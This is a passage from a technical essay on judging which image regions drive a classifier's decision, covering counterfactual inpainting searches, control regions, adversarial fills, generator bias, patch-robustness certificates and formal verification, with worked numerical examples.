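| Random | 10–20% | 87.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Attribution | 30% | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Random | 20–30% | 92.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
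| Whole animal | up to 40% | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |

The tests in the first four rows used the same guidance strength and amount of starting noise. The whole-animal test used the same guidance strength but started with less noise.

Sobieski and colleagues present the results for random masks as a sign of RCSB's versatility, which is fair. The same numbers also show how little a single flip says about a region. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to choose between an attribution region and a random one, runs the search on a photograph of a zebra, and reports only that the decision flipped. Before the report, the odds that the region came from the attribution map were even. After it, they are

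$$\frac{97.4}{87.6} \approx 1.11 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of 53 percent instead of 50. For the cheetahs and the cats, the ratio is only 1.03. With the larger regions it is 1.08 for the zebras and at most 1.01 for the other two pairs.

The 9.8-percentage-point gap for zebras isn't due to chance. If each test used about 2,000 photographs, the gap is about twelve times its standard error. Attribution maps find places where the decision flips more easily, but a difference that is clear over thousands of photographs can still be nearly useless for interpreting a single one.

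The areas in this comparison don't match exactly, and the smaller random masks make the attribution regions look better than they are. If flip rates rise with area, a random mask covering 20 percent of the image should flip between 87.6 and 92.2 percent of the zebra decisions, because 20 percent is the top of one area range and the bottom of the other. The ratio for equal areas would then be between 1.06 and 1.11.

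Two other differences favour the random masks. They can overlap the animal, so some of their flips may come from repainting the same stripes that the attribution map would have picked. They also came from the generator's training data, so the generator had been trained to fill holes of that kind. Masks that avoid the animal might flip far fewer decisions, but this experiment didn't include any.

Even so, random patches flipped the cheetah and cat decisions as often as edits that could change the whole animal did. Some attribution maps also did about as well as random masks on the zebra task, where regions of 20 percent from Occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME flipped 86.0, 87.1 and 88.4 percent of decisions, even though the random masks were smaller.

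If the attribution and random tests used the same zebra and sorrel photographs, each region must have flipped the decision on its own in at least 85 percent of them, since 97.4 + 87.6 − 100 = 85.0. In most of these photographs, then, an engineer could have flipped the decision with either region, and their conclusion about what the classifier uses would have depended on which one they chose.

### Choosing a control region

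The remedy is for the engineer to choose a control region of matched size without regard to her hypothesis. She then runs the same search in both regions and checks whether the flip rate is higher in the one she suspects. The result depends heavily on how she defines "matched".

Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, compared several controls on one classifier that assigns labels for photographic composition, such as "diagonal" or "center". Three experts in art and design marked the parts of each photograph that made a label apply. The researchers then replaced those parts with the image's average colour and counted a flip when the label's score fell below 0.5. A flip here means that the classifier drops a label, not that it reaches a chosen target class.

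| What the average colour replaced | Mean share of the image | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that the experts marked | 28% | 21% |
| Random area of the same size | 28% | 3.5% |
| A control called "edge matched" | 32% | 23% |
| Regions that a segmentation network predicted | 32% | 28% |
| Regions that fit a template for the label | 39% | 19% |
| The whole image | 100% | 76% |

The experts' regions caused six times as many flips as the random control, but slightly fewer than the edge-matched control. An engineer who ran only one of these comparisons could conclude that the marked regions are special or that they aren't, depending on which control they used.

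Dadras and colleagues rely on the random control when they conclude that the marked regions are relevant to the classifier. This control looks too easy to beat. Its average overlap with the marked regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2827, exactly equal to its share of the image, as we would expect if it consisted of scattered single pixels. Greying out scattered pixels leaves every object and line recognisable, while greying out one solid area can remove an object. The edge-matched control is too hard to beat, because its overlap with the marked regions is 0.45 and it therefore removes much of the same content.

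For the jay, a better control is a region with the same outline as the head, placed elsewhere in the image. Placing it on the bird's body tests whether the head matters more than another part of the bird, and placing it on the background tests whether the head matters more than a patch with no bird in it. The engineer should use the same photographs for all three regions, because some jays are already close to being classified as bulbuls and will flip whatever she changes.

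Suppose she does this with 200 photographs, once with strong guidance from the classifier and once with weak guidance. These invented results show how many decisions flip:

| Guidance | Head | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 196 | 190 | 180 |
| Weak | 120 | 60 | 10 |

With strong guidance, editing the head flips the decision only 1.09 times as often as editing the background, so the test barely distinguishes the two regions. With weak guidance, editing the head succeeds 12 times as often as editing the background and twice as often as editing the body. One flip under weak guidance is therefore much better evidence that the head matters than one flip under strong guidance, even though the two edited images might look alike. The real results for cheetahs and cats resemble the first row. When every region succeeds at least 97 percent of the time, the engineer has to make the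 task harder before she can learn anything from comparing them.

A control region can't show why the head was easier to use, or which concept within the head caused the flip. The generator has to keep the image realistic, so it can replace a patch of plain sky with little except more sky, but it can redraw a head's beak, eye and markings in many ways. The low count for the background may therefore come partly from the limits on what the generator can paint there, not from what the classifier responds to.

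### Region size and guidance strength

Changing a large region can easily flip a decision because many small changes add up. Suppose a photograph has a margin of −4, and changing a single colour value by its full range would change the margin by 0.01 on average. A program shifts every colour value in a region by 3 percent of that range, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, always in the direction that helps the target class. If the region covers 5 percent of the image, it contains about 9,830 colour values, and the margin rises by 2.9, which isn't enough to flip the decision. If it covers 10 percent, the margin rises by 5.9 and the decision flips, even though the calculation doesn't depend on what the region shows.

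Real classifiers aren't linear, and the generator will reject many such shifts as unrealistic, but Sobieski and colleagues' results show the same tendency. In one set of runs on the zebra and sorrel photographs, enlarging the regions from 10 to 15 percent of the image raised the flip rate from 94.3 to 99.5 percent with all other settings fixed.

Guidance strength, which sets how hard each step pushes the image towards the target class, has a similar effect. In runs with regions covering 15 percent of the image, the flip rate rose from 94.8 percent at strength 2 to 98.6 at strength 3 and 99.4 at strength 4, although the task and the rule for choosing regions stayed the same. FID, the distance from real photographs, rose from 12.7 to 15.8 over the same runs, so the extra flips came with less realistic images.

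To control for region size, an engineer can plot flip rate against area for both the suspected regions and the controls, then check whether the curve for the suspected regions stays above the other. Guidance strength has to stay fixed along each curve. The main benchmark used a strength of 3 for regions with an area of 10 percent and 1.5 for larger ones. So the drop in the flip rate for zebra decisions, from 97.4 percent at an area of 20 percent to 94.7 percent at 10 percent, probably understates how much the smaller region limits the search.

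The results of Dadras and colleagues show that size isn't the only thing that matters. Their template regions were larger than the experts' regions but caused fewer flips, and the network's regions caused many more flips than the edge-matched control at almost the same size. Comparing regions at equal area can also hide a real effect of size on the classifier. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, erased single objects from photographs and asked 19 vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, to describe the scenes before and after. The models' descriptions depended more on the size of the missing object than people's descriptions did. If a classifier also responds more strongly to large regions, an engineer may want to know that.

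Weaker guidance makes a forced flip less likely, but there is no known strength below which every flip reflects what the classifier normally uses. An engineer can only lower the strength until the control regions often fail to flip the decision, and then see which regions still flip it.

### Fills that would work anywhere

Sometimes the new content is such strong evidence for the target class that its location hardly matters. In one of Sobieski and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a photograph "guacamole", and the attribution map points to a bowl of guacamole in the background. The program fills the bowl with cabbage, and the label changes to "cabbage". This shows that the classifier recognises cabbage, but not whether the bowl's location mattered. An engineer could test that by leaving the guacamole in place and adding the cabbage to another part of the table.

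An extreme version of this problem is the adversarial patch, a small picture designed to force a classifier towards one class. In 2017, researchers at Google put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana, and a classifier that had labelled the scene "banana" labelled it "toaster". If stickers are admissible fills, the area of table under the sticker is a sufficient region, but this doesn't show that the classifier used that area to recognise the banana.

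Requiring fills to look realistic excludes the sticker, but not every fill that fools the classifier. Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's score has small, accidental bumps even among realistic images. A search for any route to the target class may find one of these bumps instead of a feature the classifier uses more generally. Bender and colleagues (2026) report that counterfactual searches that follow the gradient often produce adversarial noise.

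The 2025 paper measures this with what it calls the non-adversarial rate. The researchers train a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the first network's outputs. They then show the second network every counterfactual that flipped the first one's decision. The non-adversarial rate is the share of these counterfactuals that also flip the second network's decision. The second network should often lack the first one's accidental quirks, but it should still respond to features that the first one uses widely.

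The results can completely change the ranking of methods. The table covers a smile classifier whose training data included a copyright mark that correlated with smiling. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flips that transfer, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0 |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5 |
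| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0 |

DiME's flip rate is more than twice ACE's, but seven out of eight of its flips fail on the copy, so it has fewer transferable flips than ACE. DiME uses a diffusion model to keep its images realistic, so realism wasn't enough to make the flips transfer. On ordinary smile photographs without the mark, 91.0 percent of DiME's flips transferred, so an engineer can't assume that the transfer rate measured for one classifier holds for another.

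Realism does help. When Bender and colleagues (2025) removed the diffusion model from their method, SCE, its non-adversarial rate on synthetic squares fell from 96.1 to 41.4 percent. But SCE's high scores are less impressive than they look. SCE searches with the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, so its counterfactuals have already had to work on one imitation of the classifier before they are tested on another.

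These methods didn't confine their edits to a region chosen in advance, so the rates for a restricted search could be higher or lower. An engineer can measure them by applying the same check to her own search and its control regions. Suppose that, with strong guidance, 118 of the 196 flips from the jay's head also work on the second network, but only 18 of the 180 flips from the background do. Counting only the flips that work on both networks raises the ratio between head and background from 1.09 to 6.6, which gives her evidence that the head matters that she couldn't get from the raw flip rates.

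A second network trained to imitate the first classifier will also reproduce its faults. If the first relies on a copyright mark, the copy probably will too, and a flip that depends on the mark will transfer. This is useful for studying the first classifier, but it means that a flip can transfer and still depend on the wrong feature. A network trained from scratch on the original labels is a more independent test of whether the fill resembles the target class. But it may not use a cue that the first classifier uses, and then a flip that reveals a real fault would fail to transfer. Some adversarial changes also fool separately trained networks, so success on a second network reduces the risk that the flip is adversarial but doesn't remove it.

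### What the generator adds

The generator determines what counts as a plausible fill, and its biases can be mistaken for the classifier's. Sobieski and colleagues chose a generator trained on the same data as the classifier, because a general-purpose one can add details that the classifier could not have learned.

This removes the unfamiliar details but leaves a different problem. If two things usually appear together in the shared data, the generator and the classifier may both have learned to connect them. Suppose the bulbuls in the training photographs usually sit among berries. A search confined to the branch might add berries and flip the decision. The engineer might then conclude that the branch matters, when she has learned only that berries are enough, at least in this photograph. She still doesn't know whether changing the bark or the leaves would have made any difference, because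 nothing led the generator to change them.

A simple first check is to run the generator in the same region without the classifier's guidance. If the decision still flips to the target class in some photographs, the generator's ordinary output is enough to cause those flips, and they should not be credited to the guided search. If it never flips, guidance was needed, but the generator may still have determined which of several possible changes the guidance produced.

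A stronger check is to repeat the test with a second generator. Sobieski and colleagues tried their guidance and attribution regions with three other inpainting programs, RePaint, MCG and DDRM. These flipped between 96.0 and 99.6 percent of the zebra and sorrel decisions and at least 99.0 percent of the others, so the high flip rates don't depend on one generator. The comparison is rough because limited computing time restricted RePaint to about 400 photographs per task and MCG to about 800. All the programs also followed the gradient of the same classifier, so the flips could all come from the same adversarial weakness. Equal flip rates also don't show that the programs made the same change, so the engineer has to compare the fills for each photograph to find out.

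Wen and colleagues did a fuller version of this check, though they measured changes in descriptions rather than flips. They erased objects from photographs with Nano Banana 2, a commercial image editor, to make 1,306 edited scenes, then repeated every edit with MAT, an older inpainting model of a different type. MAT left visible traces in some pictures, but the main findings held. With either editor, the vision-language models depended more than people did on object size and less on whether the missing object was a person.

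They also looked for changes outside the erased area, since a region test is only meaningful if the rest of the picture stays the same. In one scene, removing a television also removed the pink glow of its lights from the wall. Removing larger objects tended to change the rest of the picture slightly more, but the correlation was weak, with a magnitude of 0.17. For an image classifier, copying the original pixels back outside the region is a simpler safeguard.

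If two generators agree, the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of either one, but both may have learned the same bias from similar photographs. If neither was trained on many photographs of bulbuls without berries, both will add berries, and a third generator trained on similar photographs probably will too. To test the berries separately from the bark, the engineer would have to add berries herself next to an unchanged jay, then try a branch with new bark and no berries.

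## Does a failed search show that the region does not matter?

A failed search does not show that a region doesn't matter. Suppose a search that changes only a jay's tail never produces an image that the classifier labels "bulbul". The tail is sufficient if any admissible fill flips the decision, and the search tries only a few, so an untried fill might still work. Even if none does, changing the tail might help to flip the decision when another part of the bird changes too.

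### Freezing a region

Necessity is also a claim about every admissible fill. The head is necessary if no admissible change to the rest of the image produces "bulbul". To test this, the engineer freezes the head, keeping all its original pixels, and searches the rest of the image for such a change.

| What may change | If the decision flips | If it doesn't flip |
|---|---|---|
| Only the head | The head is sufficient, and the rest of the image is not necessary | The head may be insufficient |
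| Everything except the head | The head is not necessary | The head may be necessary |

The frozen-region test is hard to run because the searched area is so large. If the frozen head covers 5 percent of the image, the generator has to repaint the other 95 percent. RCSB's generator was trained on much smaller masks, and its results start to get worse when it repaints about 40 percent of the image, so the engineer would have to freeze at least 60 percent.

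RePaint uses a generator that was never trained on masks of a particular size, but it takes more computation. Sobieski and colleagues count 2,410 passes through its denoising network for each image, compared with 100 for RCSB. The engineer could also divide the rest of the image into smaller regions and search each one separately. Any flip would show that the head is not necessary, but these searches would miss a flip that needs changes in two regions at once.

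A search can also fail because the generated image has to look realistic. A generator that has to fit a body to a jay's head will usually produce a jay's body. If every search fails, the reason may be that no real bird combines a jay's head with a bulbul's body. The head would then meet the definition of a necessary region because of how birds look rather than how the classifier works. Testing the classifier on a hybrid with the jay's head and a bulbul's body can separate the two explanations. If the classifier labels the hybrid "bulbul", the realism condition made the head necessary.

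### Why a search can miss a fill that exists

RCSB's results on zebras and sorrels show that a failed search can be misleading. Raising the guidance strength from 2 to 4 cut the failures from 5.2 to 0.6 percent of the photographs. If both runs used the same photographs, a fill existed in at least 88 percent of the cases where the search at strength 2 had failed, though a stricter standard of realism might exclude some of these fills.

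A search can also fail because it makes too few attempts. In RCSB, the only randomness is the noise placed in the region at the start, so each attempt needs new noise to produce a different image. A run with too few steps may also end before the guidance has changed the image enough to flip the decision.

Sometimes a search fails because the generator can't produce the content that would flip the decision. C-VCE, for example, almost never flipped a decision by adding a beard to a woman's face, while L-DVCE usually did. An engineer who used only C-VCE might have concluded that the classifier ignores beards.

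In Sobieski and colleagues' runs at strength 2, the flip rate rose from 94.8 to 97.7 percent when the share of original content in the starting image rose from 40 to 60 percent, possibly because the classifier's gradient is more useful when the image is less noisy. Zebras and sorrels have similar outlines, though, so the result may not hold for classes that differ in shape. For those classes, starting too close to the original image could cause failures, because the old outline may prevent the generator from drawing a new shape.

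### What a hundred failures prove

Suppose the engineer runs the search 100 times on one photograph, with new noise each time, and the decision never flips. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of 100 failures is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that this search succeeds in at most about 3 percent of runs. After $n$ runs without a success, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 failed runs.

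The limit applies to one search program, run with one group of settings on one photograph. It does not rule out a working fill. If the program would draw one once in a million runs, 100 runs would have a 99.99 percent chance of missing it. More runs won't find a working fill if the generator can't draw one.

If the search is run once on each of 100 photographs and fails every time, the limit of 3 percent applies instead to the average success rate over photographs of that kind. The search might still succeed every time on 2 percent of such photographs.

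The engineer can measure how much a failure means by running the same search on regions that she already knows are sufficient, perhaps because a realistic hybrid flipped the decision. Suppose the search succeeds in 90 percent of these regions, and she initially thinks the tail is as likely to be sufficient as not. After one failure, the probability that the tail is sufficient falls from 50 percent to

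$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 9\%.$$

This is probably too low, because regions where another test has already found a fill may be easier than most.

### Certificates against patches

To prove that a region is insufficient, the engineer must show that no fill would change the label. Researchers have developed proofs of this kind, called certificates, to defend classifiers against adversarial patches. They assume that an attacker can put any pixel values in a small square anywhere in the image, and try to prove that the label will stay the same.

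PatchCleanser, a widely used defence against adversarial patches, hides parts of the image behind masks. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states its rule formally. Suppose the image is 224 by 224 pixels and the patch is at most 32 by 32. If masks of 64 by 64 pixels start every 32 pixels in each direction, there are 36 masks, and every possible patch lies completely inside at least one of them.

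To certify a clean image $x$ with class $c$, the program applies every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. This gives 666 images. The program issues a certificate if the classifier assigns all of them the original class:

$$f(x \odot M_1 \odot M_2) = c \quad \text{for all masks } M_1, M_2.$$

Here each $M$ is 0 where the mask hides the image and 1 elsewhere. When the defended classifier later receives an image that may contain a patch, it works as follows:

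1. It classifies the image without a mask and then with each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If a mask changes the label, it adds every possible second mask. If the new label survives all of them, it returns the new label.
3. If no new label survives, it returns the label of the unmasked image.

For a certified image, this procedure returns the original class whatever the patch contains. At least one mask covers the patch completely, which makes the patched and clean images identical. The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives this masked image the original class, even when a second mask is added. So if the patch has changed the label of the unmasked image, step 2 finds the original class. Step 2 also rejects any wrong label, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the original class. This reasoning does not depend on the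 patch's content, so 666 runs of the classifier cover every possible fill.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a defence both labels correctly and certifies. The ImageNet results in the table come from Zhou and colleagues and from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Derandomised smoothing is an older method that classifies many small parts of the image separately and takes a vote. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser.

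| Defence | Patch size, as a share of the image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing | 1% / 2% / 3% | 17.7% / 14.0% / 11.2% |
| Three newer smoothing methods | 2% | 38.3% to 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 1% / 2% / 3% | 66.4% / 62.1% / 59.0% |
| PatchCURE | 0.5% / 2% | 63.5% / 53.4% |

Lyu and colleagues report 75.5 percent for their method at a patch size of 2 percent, but this figure is doubtful. They prove that at least $k$ masks cover each possible patch, which doesn't guarantee that their voting rule returns the right label. The rule returns a class that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority class if there is none. Suppose 6 of 30 masks cover the patch, and 23 of the other 24 masked images get the same wrong label. The right label then appears seven times, so the rule returns the wrong one by majority.

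Patch certificates are of limited use to an engineer who wants to explain a classifier, because they apply to the defended classifier and not to the original one inside it. A patch may still change the original classifier's decision, with the defence then correcting the label.

The certified regions are also small. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a leading smoothing method could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover about 9 percent of the image. The smallest regions in RCSB's main benchmark cover 10 percent and may be scattered. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports certificates for 29.9 to 57.3 percent of samples at a patch size of 96, but its method certifies that the right class stays among the top $k$, so the decision can still flip if $k$ is more than 1.

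### No certificate, no flip

The lack of a certificate doesn't prove that some fill can flip the decision. Certification can fail because the masks hide too much of the original object and change the label, even when no patch could change it.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) gives an example with patches covering 2.4 percent of the image. For one network, the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 percent of the images, but the defended network classified 72.8 percent correctly under an actual patch attack. About 71 percent of the images therefore had neither a certificate nor a successful attack. The attack targeted the undefended network, so a stronger one might have succeeded on some of these images.

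The study attributes the low certification rate to the network's mistakes on masked images. After the researchers trained the network on such images, PatchCleanser certified 53.5 percent. Because this training changed the network, the gain doesn't show which of the original network's uncertified images were safe.

### Checking every pixel value

Formal verification can prove facts about the original classifier. A verifier calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. If the highest possible margin is below zero, no fill in that range can flip the decision.

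Suppose a region has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, which can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the margin is

$$m = \max(0,\, a+b-1) + \max(0,\, a-b) - 1.5.$$

The first two terms can't both reach 1 at once. If both are positive, they add up to $2a-1$, which is at most 1. If only one is positive, the sum is again at most 1. The margin therefore never exceeds −0.5, so the region is insufficient. A quicker calculation that lets each term reach 1 separately only shows that the margin is at most 0.5, which doesn't rule out a flip.

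The quick calculation failed because it treated the terms separately, while the full proof divided the problem into cases. Each such term is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a complete proof can take too long for a large network.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to find large regions that cannot change the class. Their program starts with every pixel fixed and visits the pixels in order, beginning with those that affect the classifier's confidence least:

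1. It frees the next pixel, along with those it has already freed.
2. The verifier checks whether changing the free pixels by up to a limit $\epsilon$ can change the class.
3. If the verifier proves that this is impossible, the new pixel stays free.
4. If the verifier finds a change that works, the program fixes the pixel again and saves the altered image as a counterfactual.

At the end, the free pixels form a region that is provably insufficient for changes of up to $\epsilon$, and the fixed pixels are a necessary region under the same limit. If the verifier has answered every query, freeing any one of the fixed pixels would allow the class to change.

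For handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, the program fixed an average of 181 and took about three minutes per image. Changing the remaining pixels, 603 on average, provably could not flip the decision as long as the changes stayed within 5 percent of the brightness range. For traffic signs, the limit was 0.5 percent, or little more than one of the 255 brightness steps, and each image took about 14 minutes. When Wu and colleagues allowed the full range for one handwritten 0, fewer of its pixels could stay free.

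Repeating the digit test with a faster verifier that sometimes fails to reach a result raised the average number of fixed pixels from 181 to 331, although the classifier was the same. The program fixes a pixel whenever it lacks a proof, so it can fix a pixel without having found a counterfactual.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) sorts pixels into three groups: those the verifier has proved can't change the class, those for which it has found a counterfactual, and those it couldn't settle in time. In one example, a network with about 230,000 ReLUs classifies a handwritten digit. The older approach fixed a large part of the image, mostly because the verifier ran out of time. The pixels with counterfactuals covered only a small part and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit.

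Other successors have also made verification faster. VeriX+, from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), fixes fewer pixels in less time than VeriX. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains over VeriX+ on medium to large networks, and its method doesn't depend on the order of the pixels. But the classifiers in the earlier region tests are much larger than the network in De Palma and colleagues' example. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a ResNet50 applies a ReLU to about 800,000 values in its first layer alone.

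### Proofs and realistic fills

A patch certificate covers every pixel value, so it rules out any fill that would flip the decision, realistic or not. Without a certificate, the engineer doesn't know whether a realistic fill would flip it. For example, a noisy pattern in the sky above the jay might flip the decision, which would make a certificate for that region impossible. But if every realistic patch of sky leaves the decision unchanged, the region is still insufficient under the realism condition. A certificate may also be impossible because some fill changes the label to "magpie", even though none changes it to "bulbul".

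VeriX's proofs have a different gap when $\epsilon$ is small. A bulbul's head differs from a jay's by far more than 5 percent of the brightness range in many pixels, so a proof that covers changes of up to 5 percent does not show whether a realistic new head could flip the decision.

Proving that no realistic fill works would require a precise definition of "realistic". An engineer could count as realistic only the images that a particular generator can produce, and then verify the generator and classifier together. But Sobieski and colleagues note that the denoising network in such methods can be about ten times the size of the classifier, and RCSB runs it 100 times for each image. The combined calculation would be far larger than the digit network on which De Palma and colleagues' verifier ran out of time for many pixels.
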